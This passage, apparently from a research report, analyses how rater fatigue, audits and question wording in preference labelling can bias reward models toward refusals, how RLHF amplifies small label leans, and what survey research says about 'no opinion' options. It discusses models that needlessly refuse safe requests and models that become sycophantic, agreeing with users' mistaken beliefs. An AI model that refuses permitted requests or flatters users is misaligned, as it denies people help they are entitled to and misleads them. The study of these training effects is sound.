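In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the data from the five layouts for signs of fatigue. Raters worked through tweets in batches of 50. They were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to label the last tweet as hate speech than the first, and about 4.5 points less likely to label it offensive. None of the layouts showed a rise in either label as the batch went on.

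If tiredness caused the decline, it made people flag less, the opposite of growing caution. But each tweet had the same position in its batch for every rater, so the team couldn't compare ratings of the same tweet early and late in a batch. They describe fatigue or boredom as a possible cause.

Contrast between texts can also affect ratings. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one rater, after scoring several highly subjective texts in a row, noticed that the next text seemed more objective than it otherwise would have. In the same way, a question about opening a locked car might look innocent after ten questions about explosives, even to an attentive rater.

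Tired raters may also repeat the same label. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) tracked three people labelling the sentiment of texts over several batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 at the start to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches. The rise was clear for only two of the three people, and agreement fell most steeply in the batches where those two produced more long runs.

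The effect of repetitive rating on preference labels depends on the rater's habit. If the form places responses at random, a rater who keeps clicking the left-hand one will choose refusals about half the time, but one who keeps choosing whatever begins with "I'm sorry" will choose them nearly every time. A tired rater could pick up the second habit from a batch full of forbidden requests, in which the refusal is usually right.

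Harmful material may also tire raters in a way ordinary text doesn't. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) quotes a crowdworker who took a break from hate-speech labelling every half hour or so "because it's exhausting", but would "just keep going" with other tasks. A refusal spares the rater from reading a harmful answer, so distressed raters might favour refusals even where bored raters would tick fewer boxes. The interviews covered only nine people and didn't test this.

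### What is known about effort in preference labelling

No published study appears to have tested whether rating time, fatigue or pay changes how often people choose a refusal over an answer. The closest is *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), which recorded how 300 people recruited through Prolific read pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data while comparing them. The text was blurred, and raters revealed it by moving the mouse, which showed roughly where they were reading. They earned $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs.

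Raters often decided before they finished reading. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the response they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose, mostly near the end. The difference fits the effort explanation if raters reject responses because they haven't finished them. It would also arise if raters stop reading once they can see that a response is bad, which is how de Langis and colleagues interpret it.

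Skimming did not make raters agree less. Pairs of raters who agreed had looked at about 58% of the words, and pairs who disagreed had looked at 57%. The raters who disagreed read more slowly, taking 338 milliseconds per word against 315. Long reading times may therefore be a sign of doubt more than care, so a firm that used them to identify its best raters could choose the least certain ones.

The experiment used only helpfulness pairs, partly because pilot participants had found those instructions more intuitive, and it did not analyse refusals separately. The data are public, so it would take very little work to pick out the pairs that contain a refusal and check whether raters who skipped more of the answer chose the refusal more often. There may be too few such pairs for a firm result, and a correlation would not show whether skipping led to the choice or the other way round.

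Preference labels also contain a good deal of plain instability. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Suppose, ignoring ties, that each rater has a usual favourite in every pair and picks it with probability p. Then

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68

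which gives p = 0.8. On this simple model, raters depart from their usual favourite one time in five. With so few comparisons, the true repeat rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 79%. The pairs tested how well responses used personal information about the user, so the rate for refusals may be different.

Two careful raters can disagree about whether a refusal should offer an explanation, so disagreement over refusals is not always a sign of carelessness. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined comparisons on which raters had split and found that refusals based on safety or on a model's limitations were a frequent cause. Many of these disputes were about which kind of refusal was better.

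### When extra work gives errors a direction

The clearest test of whether effort can push errors in one direction comes from a task other than preference labelling. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to supply the correct one. Those with the extra work made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect.

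This supports a central part of the effort explanation, since people favoured the option that saved them work. But the work they avoided would have come after the decision. In an ordinary preference form, choosing the refusal and choosing the answer each take one click, so raters can save effort only by reading less. Extra questions can change that. Raters who want to save effort have a reason to choose the answer if choosing the refusal means explaining which rule the request breaks, and a reason to choose the refusal if choosing the answer means first confirming that every claim in it is safe.

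Instructions can also change harm judgements without making people spend longer on each item. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), raters asked to draw on their lived experience gave an average harm rating of 3.12, compared with 2.78 in the control group. They spent slightly less time per item (198 seconds against 210), but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The higher ratings therefore probably came from what raters were thinking about rather than from more thorough reading, which fits the view that the question raters are asked produces the lean toward refusal.

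### An experiment to separate the explanations

None of these studies measures how raters choose between an answer and a refusal under different amounts of work and blame, though all measure something close to it. A single experiment could measure this choice by varying three things, using pairs in which experts have judged the answer to be better than the refusal.

- **Answer length.** Each answer would have a short and a long version, say 120 and 480 words. The long version would make the same claims with more explanation, and experts would confirm that both versions beat the refusal.
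- **Audit.** Reviewers would check some raters only for approving harmful answers. They would check the others equally strictly for approving needless refusals. Raters would know which audit applied to them and would lose part of a bonus for each mistake found.
- **Wording.** The form would ask either which response is less harmful or which is the best response.

Combining the three factors gives eight versions of the task. Each rater would see both short and long answers but only one audit condition and one wording, because people can't easily forget an instruction they have just followed. Raters would earn a fixed sum per pair, so reading slowly would lower their hourly pay, as it does in much commercial work.

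The explanations predict different results.

| Change | Effort and blame | Wording of the question | People prefer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer | More refusals, mainly when reviewers check only for harm | Little change | Little change |
| Audit of both kinds of mistake | Fewer refusals | Little change | Little change |
| "Less harmful" in place of "best response" | Little change | Many more refusals | Little change, if the preference is strong enough to survive the wording |

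The last prediction distinguishes explanations based on the wording from those in which people choose answers regardless of it. If people prefer answers only when they are free to say what they like, we would expect the same jump in refusals as under the wording explanation. The experiment couldn't distinguish these two explanations, and they don't really conflict.

A longer answer gives a rater more to object to, so someone asked which response is less harmful might reject it even after reading every word. The half of the experiment that asks for the best response is therefore the fair test of effort. If longer answers lead raters in that half to choose refusals more often under both audits, effort alone is enough to cause the lean toward refusal. If this happens only when reviewers look just for harm, the lean requires both effort and blame.

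### Telling a lean from random clicking

If the answer is better than the refusal in every pair, every mistake looks like a lean towards refusals. Even a rater who clicks at random would choose the refusal half the time. The experiment therefore also needs pairs in which experts prefer the refusal because the answer is dangerous. These pairs would also make the threat of a harm audit believable, since a rater who never saw a harmful answer would soon stop worrying about approving one.

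The table shows how comparing the two kinds of pair would distinguish random clicking from a lean toward refusal. It assumes that careful raters make mistakes on 10% of each kind and that haste affects 30% of judgements.

| Raters' behaviour | Wrongly choose the refusal | Wrongly choose the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Careful throughout | 10% | 10% |
| Click at random in 30% of judgements | 22% | 22% |
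| Automatically choose the refusal in 30% of judgements | 37% | 7% |
| Automatically choose the answer in 30% of judgements | 7% | 37% |

Random clicking increases both kinds of mistake equally, while a lean increases one and reduces the other. In ordinary labels, random clicking pushes the share of refusals chosen towards 50%. If careful judges would choose the refusal in 20 of 100 comparisons, raters who click at random in 30% of cases will choose it about 29 times. That counts as a lean of nine points under the definition used for preference labels, although nobody favoured refusals. If careful judges would choose the refusal 80 times, the same raters would choose it about 71 times.

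### How many judgements it would take

Suppose a change in the task raises the share of needless refusals from 50% to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, using the usual 5% limit on false alarms, the number of independent judgements needed at each level, such as each kind of audit, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / (0.55 − 0.50)²

which comes to about 1,560. The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

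Judgements from the same person aren't independent, because some people choose refusals more than others. Statisticians express this with an intraclass correlation, which is 0 if raters don't differ in their tendencies and 1 if each rater always gives the same response. If each rater judges 20 pairs and the correlation is 0.05, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

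or to about 3,040 judgements per level. That means 152 raters per level and 304 in total, because every rater counts towards one level of each factor. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues planned for a smaller factor of 1.25, which would bring the requirement here down to 1,950.

If each rater also judged ten pairs in which the refusal is better, the total would rise to about 9,100 judgements. At 50 cents a pair, paying the raters would cost roughly $4,600, not counting bonuses, experts' fees and the recruitment site's charges. The researchers would also need a few hundred different pairs, since a result based on 20 might depend on oddities of those pairs.

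The sample needed to detect a given change is close to its largest when raters start at 50% refusals. Arena's visitors chose ethical refusals in about 14% of votes that weren't ties. If raters start at 15%, detecting a rise to 20% takes about 900 independent judgements per level. Detecting a rise from 50% to 70%, which one might expect on the second view if the wording changed, would take about 90 per level. A small pilot could therefore test the wording before anyone paid for the full experiment.

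Comparing short and long answers is more efficient than the other two comparisons because each rater sees both lengths. A rater's general preference for refusals affects both and mostly cancels out. About 1,480 judgements of each length would be enough, and the half of the experiment that asks for the best response would supply 1,520.

Testing whether blame determines which answers the shortcut favours is harder, because it requires comparing the effect of length under the two audits. With 304 raters, the best-response half could reliably detect only differences of at least about 10 percentage points between those effects. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take roughly 1,200 raters.

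Even then, losing part of a bonus is a much smaller threat than losing a job, so if the audit made no difference, that would be only weak evidence about contractors who fear dismissal. A rating firm could run a more realistic version by changing which mistakes its reviewers look for on randomly chosen teams.

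## How a small lean in the labels becomes a refusing model

A lean of five or ten percentage points can matter even if most labels would still match the choices of careful judges. Reinforcement learning can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in how often the model refuses.

### From 60% of comparisons to 75% of replies

Suppose refusals win 60% of their comparisons with answers on some class of borderline prompts. As in the earlier Bradley-Terry example, the best-fitting score gap is

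ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.405

In reinforcement learning, the standard objective is to maximise

average reward − β × KL

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's response probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and is zero if the two are identical. The weight β sets how strongly training penalises this movement. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that without any penalty, a response that 51% of raters preferred would become the only one the model gave.

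With the penalty, the best possible model has an exact form. For each prompt,

new probability of a response = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. To prove this, Xiao and colleagues rewrite the objective as a constant minus a multiple of the divergence between the new model and the one in the formula. A divergence can't be negative, so the objective is highest when the two models are the same.

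Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare refusals with answers. Training multiplies the odds of refusing by exp(0.405/β), which is about 58 when β = 0.1. A model that refuses 5% of these prompts before training has odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 58 gives odds of about 3 to 1, so the trained model refuses about 75% of the time.

The table repeats the calculation for other values, always starting from a 5% refusal rate.

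| Comparisons that refusals win | Refusal rate after training, β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.4% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 45% | 4.1% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 55% | 6.0% | 12.6% | 28.1% |
| 60% | 7.3% | 28.6% | 75.2% |

A small lean in the labels hardly matters when the KL penalty is strong (β = 1), but it dominates the result when the penalty is weak. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues more generally that a weak penalty tends to define a target distribution that concentrates its probability on a few responses. Training that reached this target exactly would therefore still produce the lopsided result.

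A lean among only some raters can be enough to cause this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider raters whose judgement shifts under stress. If 20% of labels come from such raters, and stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose one kind of response, the overall share choosing it rises by 3 points. If those responses are refusals, a rise from 50% to 53% creates a score gap of 0.12, which with β = 0.1 would raise a 5% refusal rate to about 15%. The 20% and the 15 points are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real figures.

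Raters who work for the same firm under the same conditions may also make similar errors, which makes such a shift harder to measure. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as 48 independent raters.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula is a better guide to the direction a model moves than to how far it gets, because real training seldom gets near the optimum. Kim and Kumar used a penalty weight of 0.001, at which a gap of 0.405 would multiply the odds of refusing by a number with 177 digits. Their rewards were on a different scale, so the figure doesn't describe their model, but it shows that the formula can't be a literal forecast. Developers also stop training early. Xiao and colleagues accept that this reduces the distortion, but point out that it can't remove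 it, because the training target stays the same.

It also treats every prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all of them, so learning to refuse or answer one request can make the model do the same with others. Kim and Kumar therefore added harmless prompts, scored with a separate helpfulness reward, to safety training to keep the model from collapsing into strict refusals. When Mu and colleagues varied the ratio of prompts to refuse and prompts to answer, they found a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal. A second reward can also cancel the lean. In the example above, any rule that subtracts more than 0.405 from the score of a needless refusal would make answers score higher.

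Raters can also influence the starting model. In the OpenAI study, their ideal responses made up about 3% of the worked examples used to train the model before reinforcement learning. If too many of those responses were refusals, the starting refusal rate would rise, and the reward would then increase it further. If the model in the example started at 10% instead of 5%, it would end up refusing about 86% of the time.

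The most serious simplification is to give all refusals one score and all answers another. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that the gap between average scores determines the direction of change when training pressure is weak. Under strong pressure, a few responses with very high scores can outweigh the averages.

Suppose every refusal scores 0.4, nine answers in ten score −0.1, and one answer in ten is excellent and scores 1.0. Refusals win 60% of comparisons, but training with β = 0.1 lowers the refusal rate from 5% to about 0.1% because the model learns to give the excellent answer nearly every time. Answers vary far more than canned refusals do, so this effect probably limits over-refusal wherever the model can sometimes write a very good answer. It doesn't help on prompts where all the model's answers are mediocre.

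An average over a class of prompts can also mislead. Refusals might win 90% of comparisons on half the prompts, because a policy forbids those requests, and 30% on the other half. The overall share is again 60%. A reward model that can distinguish the two halves would train the language model to refuse the first and answer the second, roughly as the policy requires. If the reward model can't distinguish them, it would favour refusals on all the prompts.

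### When no label marks a refusal down

In the OpenAI run where the model refused every safe request, the data contained too few examples of refusals ranked low on safe prompts. A reward model trained on such data has to extrapolate from forbidden prompts, where refusals should rank higher.

Suppose refusals win 95% of comparisons on forbidden prompts, a gap of 2.94 in log-odds. If a tenth of that gap carries over to safe prompts, the odds of refusing them grow 19-fold when β = 0.1, and a 5% refusal rate becomes 50%. More labels of the same kind would not help, because they would leave the same cases uncovered. Mu and colleagues concluded that preference data must be balanced and must also cover every instruction.

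### How a majority vote hides a split

When several raters judge the same pair, developers often keep only the majority's choice. This can enlarge a lean before the reward model is trained. Suppose each of five raters independently has a 60% chance of choosing the refusal. The majority will choose it 68% of the time, which raises the score gap from 0.405 to 0.77. With β = 0.1, the model that would have refused 75% of these prompts would instead refuse 99%. Dropping ties also removes evidence that raters saw little difference between the responses.

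In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues studied what reward models learn from such splits. They obtained the individual labels behind two datasets whose publishers had released only combined labels. In MultiPref, four raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs and could declare a tie or call one response slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters per pair scored each response from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

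The researchers counted a pair as split if raters disagreed about which response was better, unless all the preferences were slight or ties. Raters split on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers then sorted samples of the split pairs by cause of disagreement, and a pair could have more than one cause.

| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| One response complied and the other refused | 5% | 4% |
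| Both responses refused, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Raters wanted different amounts of detail | 38% | 44% |

Raters therefore split between a response that complies and one that refuses on roughly 2% of all MultiPref pairs and 1% of HelpSteer2 pairs. These shares are small, but OpenAI's safety labels also made up only about 1% of its reward model's data. Splits between two refusals are more common in MultiPref, which includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. Both responses in those pairs refuse, so a majority vote can only teach a model how to refuse.

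Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset, using either the combined label or every rater's label, and tested them on at least 500 new pairs. The next table gives the average probability that each reward model assigned to the response it scored higher. If a model's scores reflected disagreement between raters, this probability would be much lower for pairs that divided the raters than for pairs they agreed on.

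| Dataset and training labels | Raters agreed | Raters split | Raters split, with significant preferences on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, combined | 78.6% | 79.8% | 82.0% |
| MultiPref, every label | 66.9% | 66.3% | 69.0% |
| HelpSteer2, combined | 75.1% | 72.2% | 73.1% |
| HelpSteer2, every label | 71.8% | 67.8% | 69.4% |

The models were about as confident when raters had split as when they had agreed. Training on every label made them less confident overall, but hardly better at distinguishing split cases from agreed ones. Keeping the dissenting votes is therefore not enough to make a model's confidence reflect disagreement among raters.

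The researchers' alternative gives each response a range of scores instead of a single one. The reward model predicts an average score μ and a spread σ, which represents how much raters differ. For responses A and B, the difference in score has an average of μA − μB and a variance of

σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB

where ρ is larger for pairs that more raters called a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything beyond that as a significant one. Training adjusts the predictions to match the actual mix of labels.

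Suppose a refusal scores 0.2 higher than an answer on average. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, about 65% of raters should call the pair a tie and almost none should feel strongly. If the standard deviation is 2, about 26% should significantly prefer the refusal and 20% the answer. An ordinary reward model would record the same gap of 0.2 in both cases.

The researchers tested how often a reward model ranked a pair that raters disagreed on as more contested than one they agreed on, which guessing would get right half the time. On MultiPref, the new method was right 61.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for an ordinary reward model trained on combined labels. On HelpSteer2, it reached 58.2%, and a related method that predicts the probability of each score from 1 to 5 reached 64.8%, compared with about 48% for ordinary models. The new method also predicted raters' choices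 as accurately as before.

The improvement is modest, since the best version still gets more than a third of these rankings wrong. Developers could use it to remove contested pairs or treat them differently in training. The researchers did not train a language model this way, so the effect on refusals is unknown.

### When the lean runs towards answers

A lean towards answering is magnified in the same way. With β = 0.1, the refusal rate is 5% when the labels are evenly split, 28% when 55% of them favour refusals, and 0.7% when 45% do. The direction of the error therefore matters more than whether it is four points or six.

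The effect of a lean towards refusals also depends on how often careful judges would choose the refusal. When random clicking raises the refusal's wins from 20 to 29 in 100 comparisons, answers still win easily and training still pushes the model to answer. Random clicking can narrow a score gap but can't reverse it. A nine-point rise from another cause would do far more damage on borderline prompts where careful judges would choose the refusal 46 times in 100, because refusals would then win 55 times.

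The size of the score gap between refusals and answers sometimes doesn't matter. Some developers have a model write several responses and keep the one with the highest score, which researchers call best-of-N. If refusals always score even slightly higher than answers, this method picks a refusal whenever the batch contains one. A model that refuses 5% of the time will produce at least one refusal in 56% of batches of 16 responses and 96% of batches of 64. If refusals always score slightly lower, the method will almost never pick one.

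Shapira and colleagues tested this prediction on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They took factual questions, added a wrong suggestion from the user, and collected 64 responses that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As the number of candidates grew, best-of-N selection made another model agree more often on those prompts and less often on the rest. This supports the claim that the sign of the score gap predicts the direction of change, although the experiment did not involve refusals.

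Labels that favour answering are easy to find. On prompts that a moderation tool had flagged as illicit, refusals won only about 31% of the Arena votes that weren't ties. If a reward model fitted those votes exactly, then by the formula with β = 0.1, a model that had refused 95% of such requests would end up refusing fewer than 1%. Language models used as judges can also favour answering. Zhang and colleagues looked at response pairs built on Anthropic's harmlessness prompts where human raters had split between complying and refusing. The automatic judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%, and called the rest ties.

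Even stress might make raters favour answers over refusals. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that raters under strain will prefer emotionally supportive replies. They expect models trained on those raters' labels to respond to expressions of suicidal feeling with support more often than with formulaic refusals. They have not tested this prediction, which is the opposite of what we would expect if tired raters simply chose the safe option.

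A developer who knows the direction and size of the gap can correct for it during training. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for the unwanted behaviour, just large enough to stop training from making that behaviour more common. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but they have not tested it in a full training run. In the original example, subtracting 0.405 from the score of every refusal would return the model to refusing 5% of these prompts. That is an improvement only if 5% was closer to the right rate, and the labels can't establish that if the raters who produced them favoured refusals.

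## Whether raters should be able to say they have no preference

To correct a lean toward refusals and evasive answers during training, developers need to know how large it is, and they can't tell from the labels alone. They might keep some of it out of the labels by letting raters decline to choose. A rater who can't tell which of two accounts of car locks is right would then not have to fall back on a refusal. But an "unsure" or "skip" option also gives tired raters a quick way past pairs they could have judged. Survey researchers have argued over the same trade-off since the 1960s.

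### Opinions that change between interviews

The case for letting raters say they have no preference begins with *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), by the political scientist Converse. It used a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with 10 in 20 expected by chance.

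Converse explained this with what he called a "black and white" model. Some people hold a firm opinion and never change sides, while everyone else answers as if flipping a coin. If s is the share with firm opinions, all of them give the same answer twice, and so do half of the others by luck:

s + (1 − s)/2 = 13/20

This gives s = 0.30, so about 70% of people would be guessing on a typical question. Converse thought that under 20% had real opinions on whether government should leave housing and electric power to private business.

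Converse tested the model on that question. If the model is right, everyone who changed sides between the first two interviews was guessing, so the correlation between their second and third answers should be zero. For people who had kept to one side, the model predicted a correlation of 0.47. The actual correlations were 0.004 and 0.49. The model fitted other questions less well, and Converse allowed for a small group who had really changed their minds.

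Critics argued instead that people had stable opinions which vague questions measured badly, according to *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of the dispute. The same doubt applies to raters. In the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* experiment, people who judged the same pairs twice chose the same response 68% of the time. They may have had a favourite in every pair and departed from it one time in five, or they may have had a firm favourite in 36% of pairs and guessed on the rest. A third round of judging would not show which explanation was right, because under both, raters would make the same choice all three times in 52% of pairs. A no-opinion option would remove mostly noise if the raters were guessing, but a good deal of real information if they had a favourite in every pair.

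### What happens when people can opt out

Schuman and Presser ran many experiments in which they offered some people a no-opinion option and left others to volunteer that answer. Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) of their work gives the example of a question about whether local courts deal too harshly or not harshly enough with criminals. When the question did not mention the option, 6.8% of people said they didn't know. When it ended "or don't you have enough information about the courts to say?", 29.0% chose that answer. Smith puts the typical rise at 20 to 25 percentage points.

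Schuman and Presser also asked about two laws so obscure that almost nobody could have known them, and between 26% and 31% of a national sample gave an opinion. Many had guessed what the law did from its name. The Monetary Control Act dealt with bank regulation, but some people supported it because it sounded like a measure against inflation. A rater who knows nothing about drug interactions could similarly judge an answer about painkillers by whether it sounds responsible.

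People who give such answers do not choose at random, which matters for preference labels. Random guesses pull the result towards an even split. But if most raters who can't follow a technical answer choose the refusal because it sounds responsible, their labels pull the result towards refusals, and collecting more of these labels makes the mistaken result look more certain.

### The case against the option

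Some people without an opinion give one even when they can say they have none. Smith reproduces the wording of the survey that Converse used, which already offered that option. Interviewers said they didn't expect everyone to have an opinion on every issue, and asked whether people had one before asking what it was. The people whose answers looked random had been offered this option and had not taken it.

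A "no opinion" option also loses real opinions. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, analysed nine experiments in three household surveys. The people most drawn to the option had the least education or put little effort into answering. It was also more popular late in the survey and among people who answered secretly instead of aloud. Krosnick's theory predicts satisficing in roughly these conditions, which suggests that many people opted out to save work.

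Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues found that leaving out a no-opinion option did no harm to answers on two measures: whether people gave the same answers later, and whether their answers responded to changes in the question that ought to matter. If the option mainly removed guesses, answers should have been worse without it. In one of the group's tests, described in Krosnick (2002), *The Causes of No-Opinion Responses to Attitude Measures in Surveys*, people heard about a programme to prevent oil spills and said whether they would pay a stated amount of extra tax for it. Fewer agreed as the amount rose. Guessers would have largely ignored the amount, so it should have had less effect among people who had no way to opt out, but the effect was just as large.

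Several other results in Krosnick's review favour pressing people for an answer. Schuman and Presser compared questions with and without a no-opinion option in more than 20 experiments. The option significantly changed the relation between two attitudes in only three of them, strengthening it in two and weakening it in one. In a 1929 study, people took a true-or-false test once leaving blank whatever they didn't know and once guessing. Their score was the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, so pure guessing should have added nothing, yet scores rose when people guessed. Polls of Ohio elections also predicted the results better when they counted undecided voters as supporting the candidate they said they were leaning towards.

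Gilljam and Granberg's study of nuclear power comes closest to measuring how much information is lost by offering an opt-out. They asked three questions about building nuclear plants, and only the first offered a no-opinion option, which 15% of people took. Most of those people gave opinions on the later two questions. Their answers correctly predicted how they voted in a referendum 76% of the time, compared with 94% for everyone else. The people who had opted out held weaker opinions, but their answers were still informative.

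### The question reopened online

Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, ran a new experiment because most polling now happens online. They recruited 4,810 Americans through Prolific, which also supplied participants for several of the experiments on refusals and rating. The researchers told everyone that they could skip any question, then asked whether they supported or opposed eight policies. Only half of the participants saw a "don't know" option below the two answers.

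People left a question unanswered only 10 times out of 19,240 when they saw no "don't know" option, but said "don't know" or skipped 2,868 times (15%) when they saw one. Telling people only in the instructions that they may skip is therefore almost the same as forcing a choice, at least for people like these. One participant, who had said "don't know" about the federal estate tax and later had to answer without that option, wrote to complain that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

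How often people chose the option depended heavily on the subject. About 6% chose it on the minimum wage and 38.5% on the estate tax. Those who still answered were more certain of their answers than people who weren't offered the option, by 0.2 standard deviations on average and 0.6 on the estate tax.

The option barely changed the overall balance of opinion among those who took a side. The average shift was one percentage point, small enough to be chance, and the largest was three points, on Covid vaccine mandates. Shifts were larger among people who had answered at most one of five factual questions about politics correctly. The share of this group who favoured keeping the estate tax fell from about half without the option to 39% with it. Their support shifted by 7.2 points on abortion and 5.6 on an infrastructure bill, while the best-informed people's answers hardly changed on these questions.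 Three of the eight questions did not show the expected pattern.

Elkjær and Wlezien estimate that 37% of the people who would have said "don't know" guessed at random when they weren't given that option, and that the rest had a preference. The share guessing was 73% among the least informed and 4% among the best informed. The estimate assumes that people who opt out to save effort have the same preferences, on average, as people who answer. This is doubtful for raters, because choosing the long answer may take more reading than choosing the refusal.

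### Why the results differ

Both sides of the dispute find that less informed people opt out more. They disagree about the answers those people would otherwise have given, partly because their surveys worked differently. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues analysed face-to-face and telephone interviews from around 1990, in which people could say "I don't know" without being offered the option. Elkjær and Wlezien mention a large collection of mainly telephone polls in which the median share of such replies was about 4%. In their own experiment, it was 0.05% when the screen did not show the option. Leaving the option out therefore forces more people to guess in online surveys than in interviews, and raters work online.

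What "don't know" means also depends on the subject. Most Americans have a view on abortion, so someone who says "don't know" about it may just want to move on, but many really don't know what the estate tax does. Preference labelling includes both kinds of question, since almost anyone can judge two birthday messages but few people can judge two explanations of a drug interaction.

The researchers also measured quality differently. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues tested whether answers were stable and responded sensibly to the question. Answers can pass both tests even when the share of people on each side is wrong in one group. Elkjær and Wlezien looked at those shares. Their measure is closer to what matters for training, because a reward model learns its score gaps from the share of comparisons that each kind of response wins on each kind of prompt.

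Surveys and labelling also have different aims. Pressing people for their opinion of a tax may bring it out, and they are the authority on what it is, but a rater asked which medical answer is correct may be wrong. Pressing raters to choose helps only if their hunches are right more often than chance, as they were in the true-or-false test, and if the raters don't share a preference for caution.

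### Four reasons for not choosing

A rater who doesn't pick a winner may mean one of several things, and each calls for a different response from the developer.

| Choice on the form | What the rater is reporting | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | The responses are equally good | Train the reward model to give them similar scores |
| Both bad | Neither response is acceptable | Get a better response before using the pair |
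| Unsure | The rater has read both and can't decide | Ask more raters, and treat the pair as contested |
| Outside my knowledge | The rater can't check what the responses claim | Send the pair to a specialist |

Of these, only a tie gives the reward model information about the gap between the two scores. Developers can count a tie as half a win for each response, in which case the penalty under the Bradley-Terry formula is lowest when the gap is zero. This is a mistake when the rater had no idea which response was better. If specialists would strongly prefer an answer to a needless refusal, recording the rater's confusion as a tie trains the model to score the two equally.

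The Bradley-Terry formula cannot represent a verdict that both responses are bad, because it uses only the difference between their scores. Two bad replies and two excellent ones can therefore produce the same label. Most of the winning replies in Chehbouni and colleagues' audit were harmful or failures, so "both bad" would have been a fair verdict on those pairs. From such verdicts, the developers would also have learned how few good replies they had.

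Survey evidence suggests that "unsure" and "outside my knowledge" are both common answers, though they are easy to confuse. Smith reports that the 1956 election survey let people say that they had no opinion or that they were "not sure, it depends". Of those who took no side, 61% had no opinion, 34% said it depended, and 5% were unclear. A safety rater who is torn between a helpful answer and a cautious refusal resembles the people who said it depended. That rater may understand the pair well, and a specialist in the subject might be just as torn.

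Many preference datasets merge these choices or leave some of them out:

- **Anthropic's 2022 data** leaves out the weakest preferences. Raters who couldn't decide had good reason to click near the middle, so discarding those labels worked as a hidden opt-out that recorded no reason.
- **InstructGPT's instructions** used the tie for doubt as well, so a tie could mean that the responses were equal or that the rater couldn't tell which was more likely to do harm.
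- **HelpSteer2's separate scores** show whether two equal responses were both bad or both good, which a tie in MultiPref does not. That information disappears if a developer keeps only the gap between the scores.
- **Arena** has given visitors separate buttons for a tie and for two bad responses. Pasch's analysis has a single column for ties, so some of the tied votes on refusals may have come from visitors who thought the two responses equally good, and others from visitors who disliked both.

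A form that offers a tie but no "unsure" button will probably collect some ties from raters who are unsure. An online survey of 1,282 students at an Austrian university tested a similar choice by randomly assigning students different answer options. Adding "don't know" to a scale with a middle category cut the use of the middle by 7 to 17 percentage points. Adding a middle category to a scale with "don't know" cut the use of "don't know" by only 1 to 3 points. Apparently, some students without an opinion had been using the middle category to avoid taking a side, but few students with a moderate opinion had been using "don't know".

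The wording of the extra buttons also matters. Hippler and Schwarz (1989), in *No opinion filters*, found that people who saw a strongly worded no-opinion option expected harder follow-up questions requiring more knowledge. A button reading "I lack the expertise to judge this" might similarly discourage a rater who knows enough to choose but doubts they could defend the choice to a reviewer. "I can't check the claims in these responses" describes the problem without asking raters to judge their own competence.

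### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how an opt-out can remove or create a lean. A developer collects one label for each of 1,000 pairs, each containing an answer and a refusal. Raters can judge 600 of the pairs and favour the answer in 70% of them. They can't judge the other 400, and in 75% of those they default to the refusal.

If raters must choose, they pick the answer in 420 of the pairs they can judge and 100 of the pairs they can't, or 52% of all pairs. The table shows the results when raters can opt out.

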